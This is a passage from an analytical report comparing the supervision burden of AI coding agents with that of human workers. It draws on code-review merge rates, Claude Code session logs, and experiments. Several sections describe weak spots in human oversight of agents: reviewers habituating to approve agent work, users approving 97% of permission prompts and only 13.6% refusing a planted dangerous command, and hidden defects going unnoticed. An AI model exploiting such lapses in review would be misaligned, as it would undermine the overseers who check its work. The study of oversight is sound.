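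Kwa and colleagues accept that the bias exists and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the participants succeeded. They think it makes AI models look worse, because a model that completes a ten-hour task is credited with only, say, six hours. They conclude that they may be underestimating the pace of progress.

The contributor worries, however, that METR's data could make progress look too fast, because successful attempts make easier tasks look too short and, the contributor suspects, METR's own estimates for 21 tasks are too long. The contributor's own tester was paid more for reporting more hours, and METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and ten for the hard version. Yet when the contributor repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed. In replies to the post, METR's researchers said they wished they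 had human attempts for every task, but had already spent more than $150,000 on such attempts.

METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths, but a manager would want to know about them. A contractor who openly gives up saves the manager checking time, while one who submits a wrong guess leaves the manager to find the error. Both kinds of failure probably occurred among METR's participants, but the task lengths would be the same either way. The study also didn't need to measure review time, because a program scored the tasks.

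Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 model and found that it had given up too early in 16. In 31 failed runs by the older GPT-4, the most common problem was repeating actions that had already failed, which happened in 12. METR has recordings of the human attempts, so someone could sort the failed ones into the same categories. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings, but they were studying how participants spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit the answer.

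Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human participants, using the same method as for the models. It was only about 90 minutes, although METR would have paid for eight hours. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low, and they warn against comparing the two directly. Still, a company that gave contractors similar incentives might see similar failure rates and would have to supervise them accordingly.

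The participants' lack of context also mattered. METR gave a few real problems from one of its internal software projects to outside contractors and to its own maintainers, the people responsible for the software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On one problem, a maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 81, and both solutions were good enough to use unchanged. If reviewing the contractor's solution also took five minutes, delegating the problem would save the maintainer no time, and the supervision ratio would be 6% measured against the contractor's time and 100% measured against the maintainer's.

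## Code review, where people and agents face the same reviewers

Software maintainers now review changes from people and from AI agents in the same queue. A contributor opens a pull request, which contains the proposed edits and explains their purpose. Automated tests usually run first. A reviewer then reads the edits, considers what they might break, and either approves the request or asks for changes. The contributor revises the work, and eventually someone with permission merges the request into the project or closes it unmerged. GitHub, a website that hosts many of these projects, stores the versions, comments and decisions.

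Code review is the closest thing to a direct comparison of people and agents, because both can work on the same project, under the same rules and with the same reviewers. The employer surveys and hospital records cover only people, so comparing them with agents means comparing different kinds of work. But the code review record begins when the contributor opens the pull request, so it leaves out the briefing and any interruptions during the coding session.

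A correct change can still take a long time to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Most did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a request. Respondents said their effort depended on whether the request was limited in scope, explained its reasons, and came with evidence beyond the automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. If any of this is missing, the reviewer has to supply it.

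### A blind review of old and new patches

Reviewers on GitHub can usually see who submitted a change, which may affect their decision. METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem in a study published in March. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of edits) for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR wanted to find out how many of the patches that pass these tests would also satisfy the software's maintainers.

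METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 agent patches and 47 human ones. The agent patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the latest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human patches were the original solutions, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

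The reviewers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had already accepted all of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so at least half of the rejected patches must have been close, and many of the objections were probably minor. As with the radiologists and lawyers, some corrections depend on who is reviewing.

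METR adjusted the agents' scores by dividing them by 68%, because a patch good enough to merge had only a 68% chance of acceptance in this experiment. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, which suggests that about half the patches were good enough. The human patches score 100% by definition. This adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted a tenth of bad patches, the same 34% rate would mean that only 41% of the agent's patches were good enough.

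The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so a raw rate of 34% could mean an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

Even after the adjustment, agents scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. It counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, which seems reasonable because maintainers who looked at failed patches for 27 problems found only one problem where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

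The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference could come from the project or the reviewer.

Maintainers also recorded whether they rejected each patch mainly because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was badly written by the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect this improvement, which could still save reviewers time, since asking for a clearer variable name presumably takes less work than finding a hidden bug.

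METR warns that the study did not compare people and agents under equal conditions. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work before a project merges it. The study therefore compared the agents' first drafts with finished human patches. Feedback could have raised the agents' scores, as it may have done in the tests on Upwork jobs.

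Other conditions differed from normal review. Maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches. They also agreed to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Newer models might do better, and METR does not claim that the agents it tested were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The study measures how often a first attempt needs correction, but not how many rounds it takes to finish the work.

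### Merge rates on real projects

Studies of GitHub records include those later rounds, but contributors choose which tasks to give to agents, and reviewers often know who wrote the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the closest match between agent and human work. It compares pull requests that developers wrote using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to other pull requests by the same developers in the same 157 projects. The agent pull requests date from February to April 2025.

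*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) used a larger sample of work by five agents but matched it less closely to human work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined requests opened in five projects from January to June 2025. Almost all the agent requests in its comparison came from one agent, Devin.

| Study | Agent requests | Human requests | Agent requests merged | Human requests merged |
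|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567 | 567 | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Pham and Ghaleb | 31,268 | 6,135 | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,059 | 953 | 41% | 80% |

Projects merged human requests more often in all three studies, but the gap ranges from 6 percentage points to 39.

Watanabe and colleagues also found that 54.9% of merged agent requests and 58.5% of merged human requests went in without revision, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the merge rates, this means that 46% of all agent requests and 53% of all human requests were merged as submitted. Counting all the others as corrected gives correction rates of 54% for agents and 47% for people. Both are probably too high, because authors sometimes revise their work without a reviewer asking, and projects close some requests for reasons unrelated to quality, such as someone else having already solved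 the problem.

Requests that needed revision took a similar amount in both groups, with a median of two further sets of edits. Of the revised agent requests, 47.7% needed bug fixes. Claude helped write the revisions in 41.1% of the revised agent requests, so developers did not make all the corrections by hand. If 41.5% of merged human requests change after submission, many of the human patches in METR's blind review had probably already been corrected.

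The same developers submitted both kinds of request, so they may have checked Claude's work before anyone else saw it. That checking is part of the oversight burden, but the GitHub record doesn't include it. A low correction rate in review could mean that the developer had already made many of the corrections.

Some of the requests that Pham and Ghaleb counted as human may have come from AI tools. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked the human requests in the same public dataset and removed 1,044 that they attributed to bots or AI. The removed and remaining requests total 6,618, the same number that Pham and Ghaleb started with. If the mislabelled requests were merged at the agents' rate, the true human merge rate would be about 84% instead of 82.8%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

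Pham and Ghaleb also followed the code after submission. Developers later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.1% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. The difference could reflect rework that the merge rate doesn't capture, or the type of task, since agents wrote more documentation and tests, which tend to change quickly.

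### Approval and the right to merge

The 39-point gap in the five projects comes mostly from who is allowed to merge. Qi and colleagues found that someone other than the author, who could be a colleague on the project, approved 53% of human requests and 35% of agent requests. Projects merged 96% of the approved human requests and 95% of the approved agent requests, so the remaining difference comes from requests that nobody else had approved. Of these, 61% of the human requests were still merged, usually because the author had permission to merge them, compared with only 12% of the agent requests.

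If unapproved human requests had been merged at the agents' rate of 12%, the overall human rate would have been about 57% instead of 80%. By that calculation, unapproved merges account for about 23 points of the 39-point gap, and the difference in approval accounts for most of the rest. People other than the author merged nearly the same share of agent requests (39%) as human requests (35%).

The direction of the approval gap also varies by project. At Airbyte, outside reviewers approved 72 of 169 agent requests but only 17 of 162 human ones, because authors there mostly merged their own work. At CrewAI, they approved 31 of 283 agent requests and 205 of 284 human ones.

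Two pull requests at CrewAI show how little the outcome can depend on the code. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated some text. An AI-written review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. A comparison of merge rates would count the first request as a failure for the agent and the second as a success for the person.

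### Merging without comment

Most merged agent pull requests show no sign of correction. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 of them and found that 79.1% had neither revisions after feedback nor edits by reviewers. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7%, reviewers made edits themselves. The remaining 5.5% were unclear.

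A maintainer who studies a patch for 20 minutes and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who merges it without reading it, so we can't conclude that four in five requests needed no supervision. Peralta and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of human involvement "remains unquantified" even where they could see that involvement.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Of 353 rejected requests in the same study, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

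A merge doesn't prove that the work was correct either, though a merge rate counts every merged change as a success. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged agent changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful. Nine produced no significant improvement or made things worse, and 14 changed how the software behaved on inputs their tests didn't cover. The sample favoured small changes that were easy to run. There was also no human group, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

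Of the 33,596 agent requests that Duma and colleagues examined, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI tools. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people could be higher.

Human requests also often lack visible review. In projects with both kinds of request, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent requests and 30.8% of human ones. But 25.9% of people's comments on agent requests were instructions to AI tools, such as telling an agent to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human requests. Counting all these comments as review would therefore conflate checking the work with giving instructions.

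Authors also review their own agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed merged requests from 2,860 projects and recorded which people had taken part. The table gives averages across projects.

| People who took part in the review | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
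| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent request usually means the developer who ran the agent. By that definition, about 25% of agent requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author instead, the developer is a separate reviewer, and the agents' share rises to about 66%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both definitions are defensible, although switching between them reverses the comparison. The developer's time counts toward the oversight burden either way. The definition matters more for escaped errors, because a developer who has just worked with an agent may miss the same problems it did.

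In mid-2025, over 50% of the merged pull requests from agents in this sample had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the roughly 14% for pull requests from people. Earlier studies may therefore understate how often people now review agents' work.

Yet reviewers may be examining that work less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Requests did not get smaller, and approval of human requests in the same projects fell over the same period. The paper interprets this as reviewers growing used to approving agents' work. The reviewers may also have learned which errors to look for, or become better at choosing tasks for agents. Any of these could lower the correction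 rate without the agents improving.

These two trends are compatible, since more requests can receive some review while each review becomes less thorough. A few heavy users can also distort the overall figures. Among organizations that develop AI, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for requests with AI use than for those without. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

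### Easier tasks for agents

Developers may also give agents work that needs less checking. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 18.8% of agent requests and 4.5% of human ones involved tests, and agents also did more documentation and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Reviewers seem to check such work less often. Among projects that sometimes merge without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the unreviewed share varied much less, from 8% to 14%.

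Differences in the mix of work could hide a real difference between people and agents or create a false one. Suppose reviewers correct 10% of documentation changes and 40% of new features, whoever wrote them. If 70% of an agent's requests are documentation and the rest are features, its correction rate is 19%. A person with the opposite mix has a rate of 31%. The agent would seem to need much less correction, even though the two are equally good at each kind of work.

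The mix of tasks doesn't always favour agents. In Pham and Ghaleb's sample, 43% of agent requests added features, compared with 28% of human ones. A label such as "feature" covers everything from a new button to a redesigned system, so requests in the same category may not be equally hard.

The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers helped improve 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex may need less help, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests developers may give it simpler or better-defined tasks. Projects' review habits could also explain some of the difference.

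### Correction rates without review times

Code review records can show whether a change needed revision, what kind of problem needed fixing, and sometimes who fixed it. The closest comparison between people and the agents of early 2025 suggests that people's pull requests were accepted without revision somewhat more often, and that revisions were about the same size for both. The records don't show how much time reviewers spent, so they can't establish that agents needed a similar amount of supervision.

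The time between opening and merging a pull request is a poor measure of how long a reviewer spends on it, because much of that time may be waiting. Watanabe and colleagues report medians of 1.23 hours for agents' pull requests and 1.04 hours for people's, but a reviewer might have spent only five minutes of that hour on the request. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the time until review became 3.5 times as long while comments became rarer.

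Com ​counts are not much better as a measure of review time. A comment can take ten seconds to write or follow an hour of testing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that conversations between reviewers and authors went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found more comments on pull requests from four of the five agents it studied than on human pull requests. But Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agent pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. The samples differ, and some comments come from AI tools.

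A larger request might take more or less time to review. The agent requests in Watanabe and colleagues' sample added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for people, and their descriptions had 355 words, compared with 56. A longer description takes more time to read but may save the reviewer from working out what the code is for.

Differences in review time could easily matter more than the observed difference in correction rates. Suppose a competent developer would need an hour to make a change, each review takes 10 minutes, and each corrected request needs one more review of the same length. At the observed correction rates of 47% for people and 54% for agents, review would take 24% of that hour for people's requests and 26% for agents'. The agents' figure would rise to 39% if their requests took 15 minutes to review, and fall to 15% if clear descriptions cut each review to 6 minutes.

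METR asked its maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper patch themselves, but the published results include neither figure. Dividing the review time by the writing time would give the review part of the supervision ratio for both people and agents, under the same blind conditions.

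## Logs and experiments on how much supervision agents get

A developer may spend an hour directing an agent before anyone opens a pull request, and coding tools log that work. The logs record every instruction the user typed, every action the agent took and every time either of them stopped the work, but not whether the user was reading the agent's output in between or doing something else. Researchers can therefore use these logs to count interventions, but can't get from them the hours needed to calculate a supervision ratio.

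### Interruptions and approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides logs from Claude Code into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work on an instruction and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

New Claude Code users, with about ten sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so interruptions alone don't measure how much they supervised it. Claude Code asked for permission before every action by default, but users could turn this off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%.

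Suppose a turn has six actions, each approval takes five seconds, and each interruption takes two minutes. A new user who approves every action and interrupts 5% of turns spends an average of 36 seconds per turn, 30 on approvals and 6 on interruptions. An experienced user who approves nothing in advance and interrupts 9% of turns spends about 11 seconds. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but spends less than a third as much time on these two activities. If the experienced user also watches the agent for 25 seconds per turn, the total is back to 36 seconds, but the log would not show the watching time. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would also lead to more interruptions.

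Claude itself classified the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was overdoing it | 17% |
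| The request was unclear or left something out | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If that share also holds for experienced users, they made about three such interruptions per 100 turns. Some of those may have been due to poor briefing, with users leaving out technical details the agent needed.

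Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes it more likely that the fall reflects a real improvement and not just people paying less attention. It is still hard to say how much the supervision burden fell, because the amount of work in a session can change. If the average session had shrunk from two hours' worth of work to 73 minutes' worth, interventions per hour of work would not have changed.

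### Why users push back ten times as often as they interrupt

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for new users in Anthropic's data. But after another 45.7% of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

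Timing probably explains most of the difference. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half, so the agent had usually finished before anyone could find a mistake. Users also can't report that a new button doesn't work until the agent has added it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents run, and users like them would find problems only afterwards. Interruptions therefore mostly reflect monitoring during a turn, while pushback reflects review and correction after it.

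Pushback also has a broader definition that includes users changing their minds ("actually, let's do X instead"), which could happen even if the agent did everything right.

Pushback is also harder to count than interruptions, which are clearly recorded in the log. Baumann and colleagues used an AI model to judge which messages were pushback, and it matched human judgments on 79 of the 100 messages they checked. If its error rate is the same in the full dataset, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if every error is a false alarm, to about 67%, if every error is a miss. Even at 25%, users pushed back more than five times as often as they interrupted.

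Users pushed back often, but an AI model still gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. Sessions averaged about 13 user messages, so at these rates of interruption and pushback, a typical session would have had about six instances of either. Together they would take six minutes at one minute each, or half an hour at five minutes each.

The rates of interruption and pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. Over much of that period, the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. If agents did more work per turn, the supervision ratio could have fallen even though users pushed back about as often.

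These figures come from 589 early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The data leave out sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's work entirely, because the tool publishes a log only when the user saves some code. Including those sessions would probably raise the pushback rate.

### How often the agent asks

The two sets of logs differ on how often Claude Code asks for help. Anthropic found that it stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

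The two studies may have counted different things. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question with a set of possible answers. Baumann and colleagues use this tool as their example of a clarifying question, and their logs contain 8,601 uses of it, or 3.8 per 100 user messages. Since that is close to 3%, they may have counted only questions asked through the tool and missed those in ordinary text. Anthropic's list of reasons for Claude stopping is broader and includes seeking approval and gathering test results. The studies also covered different users and months.

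Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not ask questions at the right moments. If, for example, a question takes one minute to answer and a correction takes five, questions save time only if more than one in five prevents a correction. Neither set of logs gives that share, so we can't tell from the number of questions whether Claude Code behaves more like the flagging worker or the silent one.

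### Code that nobody keeps

In Baumann and colleagues' sample, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the saved version of the project. Users chose to leave out most of the rest. In a manual check of 100 such deletions, 92 had left no trace in the final code.

The discarded code adds to the oversight burden only if someone has to read it before deciding to drop it.

The share of code kept was 44.3% in the first version of the dataset, released in April. Better agents may explain the rise since then, but the dataset also grew from 205 to 707 projects, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell.

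Users kept 65.0% of agents' code when agents wrote practically everything, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that in the first case the code may have been closer to what users wanted, or users may have checked it less carefully. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote practically everything, 0.15 when the work was shared and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. However, the projects may also have differed, and a single rule in the scan accounted for a third of the weaknesses.

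### Longer tasks at OpenAI

A turn can be anything from fixing a typo to an hour of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting its researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person, which is also how the supervision ratio measures work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

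One five-minute intervention adds 1.4 percentage points to the supervision ratio of a six-hour task, and ten add 14. Both cases count as "one or more" in OpenAI's figure. At the 15% to 25% estimated for new hires, the same task would take 54 to 90 minutes of other people's time. An agent could therefore need help with most such tasks and still take less time to supervise than a new hire, depending on how long briefing and review take, which OpenAI doesn't report.

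The figure also leaves out failed tasks, so it doesn't count the time researchers spend helping agents that fail anyway, even though that time is part of the supervision burden. OpenAI used an automated classifier to classify tasks as successful, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

People may supervise agents less closely on complex work than on simple work. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks its business customers and other developers gave them, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so researchers could hardly have watched most of the agents' work as it happened.

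OpenAI also reports that its researchers now ask one another for less technical help. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours. If new employees elsewhere also take their questions to an agent, they use less of their colleagues' time today than the surveys from 1982 and 1992 found, and an agent would have to need less supervision to match them.

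### Giving every agent the same supervisor

In the logs, different people supervise different agents on different work, whereas *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same tasks and the same supervisor. It rebuilt 109 programming tasks from recorded sessions and used an AI model to play the original user. After each turn, this simulated user reads a summary of what the agent did, then either stays silent or sends a message. Each explicit correction adds 1 to the agent's correction score, and each hint adds 0.2.

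| Model | Runs passed | Correction score per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92, so models that passed more often generally needed less correction. Some of this is to be expected, because incomplete work both fails the test and leads to corrections. The pass rate was a good guide to which models would need much more correction, but a poor one for choosing between models with similar pass rates. For example, the two GLM models passed less often than GPT-5.5 but needed slightly fewer corrections, although a difference of 0.05 or 0.06 may well be chance.

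The score counts corrections but doesn't include how long they take. MiniMax-2.7 needed 0.79 more corrections per task than Claude Opus 4.8. If each correction takes three minutes, that adds about 2.4 minutes per task, and differences in reading time could easily be larger.

The simulated user's messages seem realistic. When people had to pick the real user from a pair of conversations, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But unlike a real user, the simulated user can't interrupt a turn or look at the screen. Its feedback also follows what the original user said, so it may overlook mistakes that the original agent didn't make.

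Chatrath and colleagues, whose two clinical-audit systems were almost equally accurate but needed different amounts of review, also gave every agent the same cases. Each agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and a policy determines which verdicts go to a clinician. The researchers use one set of cases to choose the policy that reaches the target with the least review, then test it on held-back cases.

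The review rates of 39.2% for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5 are surprisingly high. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time, so it needed only 3.2 more percentage points to reach 76%. A clinician who always corrected wrong verdicts could make up that difference by reviewing 3.2% of cases if the policy sent only wrong verdicts, or about 12% if it picked cases at random.

The rest of the 39.2% presumably allows for clinicians' mistakes, bad luck on the held-back cases, or both. Chatrath and colleagues assume a certain quality of human review, so a hospital with better or worse reviewers would need different rates. The comparison between the two systems is therefore more informative than either review rate.

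### Checks that can't find the mistake

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the hidden defects, even though they nearly always did some checking. It would therefore be risky to assume that reviewers find most mistakes.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or else find the mistake by reading the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect:

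| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. The biggest drop came early, when participants reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what might be wrong. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realize what it meant. If any extra check counts as a review, the review rate was 92%, but participants fixed only 39% of the defects.

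Keyboard activity would also be a misleading measure of care. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent that time reading or thinking.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The overall share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did, though practice could explain some of that improvement.

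A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed an automated test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the one with the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, even one success may make a reviewer less careful, which would make rare failures especially hard to catch.

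### Showing people the agent's steps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether better displays help people supervise an agent that browses the web and lists its actions. They ran three studies of 12 people each.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and could watch, correct or take over. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

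The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the main steps, the citation format explained the answer in text with links to screenshots, and the specification format listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
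| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps behind it looked reasonable. A person can search the right website in a sensible order and still copy down the wrong price, and a flowchart would make that search look good. The specification format drew attention to the requirements the answer had to meet, which may be why it did best. However, each format came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain some of the results.

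These reviews took a long time for small tasks, partly because participants were thinking aloud. If a task takes 20 minutes by hand, an 8.7-minute review alone makes the supervision ratio 44%. Reviewers using the best format still misjudged about a third of the wrong answers.

The third study tested the redesigned screen, which was based on the specification format. The screen made participants faster by 0.65 standard deviations but not meaningfully more accurate, with a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. It also raised their confidence by 0.85 standard deviations when they missed an error.

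### Approving without reading

Permission prompts are the most frequent kind of supervision in many coding sessions. Users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, submitting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Users seem to pay most attention when they can still change direction before the agent edits any code.

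An approval rate of 97% might be appropriate, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which it would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

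If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes five seconds to answer, and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they would spend about ten hours answering prompts for each dangerous command they stopped.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused six of the commands it allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total blocked only to 943 (89.6%).

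Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during sessions, because the stakes didn't change as a session went on.

The new default took effect on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Later logs will therefore contain fewer approvals even if agents make just as many mistakes, so the drop won't be evidence of better work.

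### Supervision given and supervision needed

Logs record how much supervision people gave, and experiments suggest that this is often less than the work needed. Figures from Dissanayake and colleagues give a rough estimate of the gap. Participants spent an average of 7.8 minutes on tasks with hidden defects, and 10.8 minutes on the ones where they fixed the defect. If every one of these tasks had taken 10.8 minutes, the total time would have been 39% higher. The true gap could be smaller, because the 10.8 minutes include repairs, or larger, because someone running the wrong tests might need much more than three extra minutes.

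A company that used its logs to decide how much supervision to provide would therefore risk continuing to miss the errors its staff miss now. A drop in interventions is better evidence of progress if someone also counts the missed errors.

People's work may also get too little supervision, as the low detection rate for prescribing errors at the Australian children's hospital suggests. None of the experiments on agents asked participants to check a person's work under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether reviewers miss more errors when an agent did the work.

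## How to compare people and agents on the same work

The main figures on people and agents are in different units, so most of them can't be compared directly. Each percentage in the table is the third column divided by the fourth.

| Who did the work | Figure | What it counts | Divided by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employees | 14.5% and 17.7% | Hours of informal help from others | Paid hours in the first three months | Barron and colleagues |
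| A vendor's developers | About 50% | The client's extra coordination hours | Hours the developers worked | Dibbern and colleagues |
| AI models | 27% | Time to review an attempt | Time an expert needs for the task | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Trainee radiologists | 14.5% | Reports with any discrepancy | Scans reviewed | Dean and colleagues |
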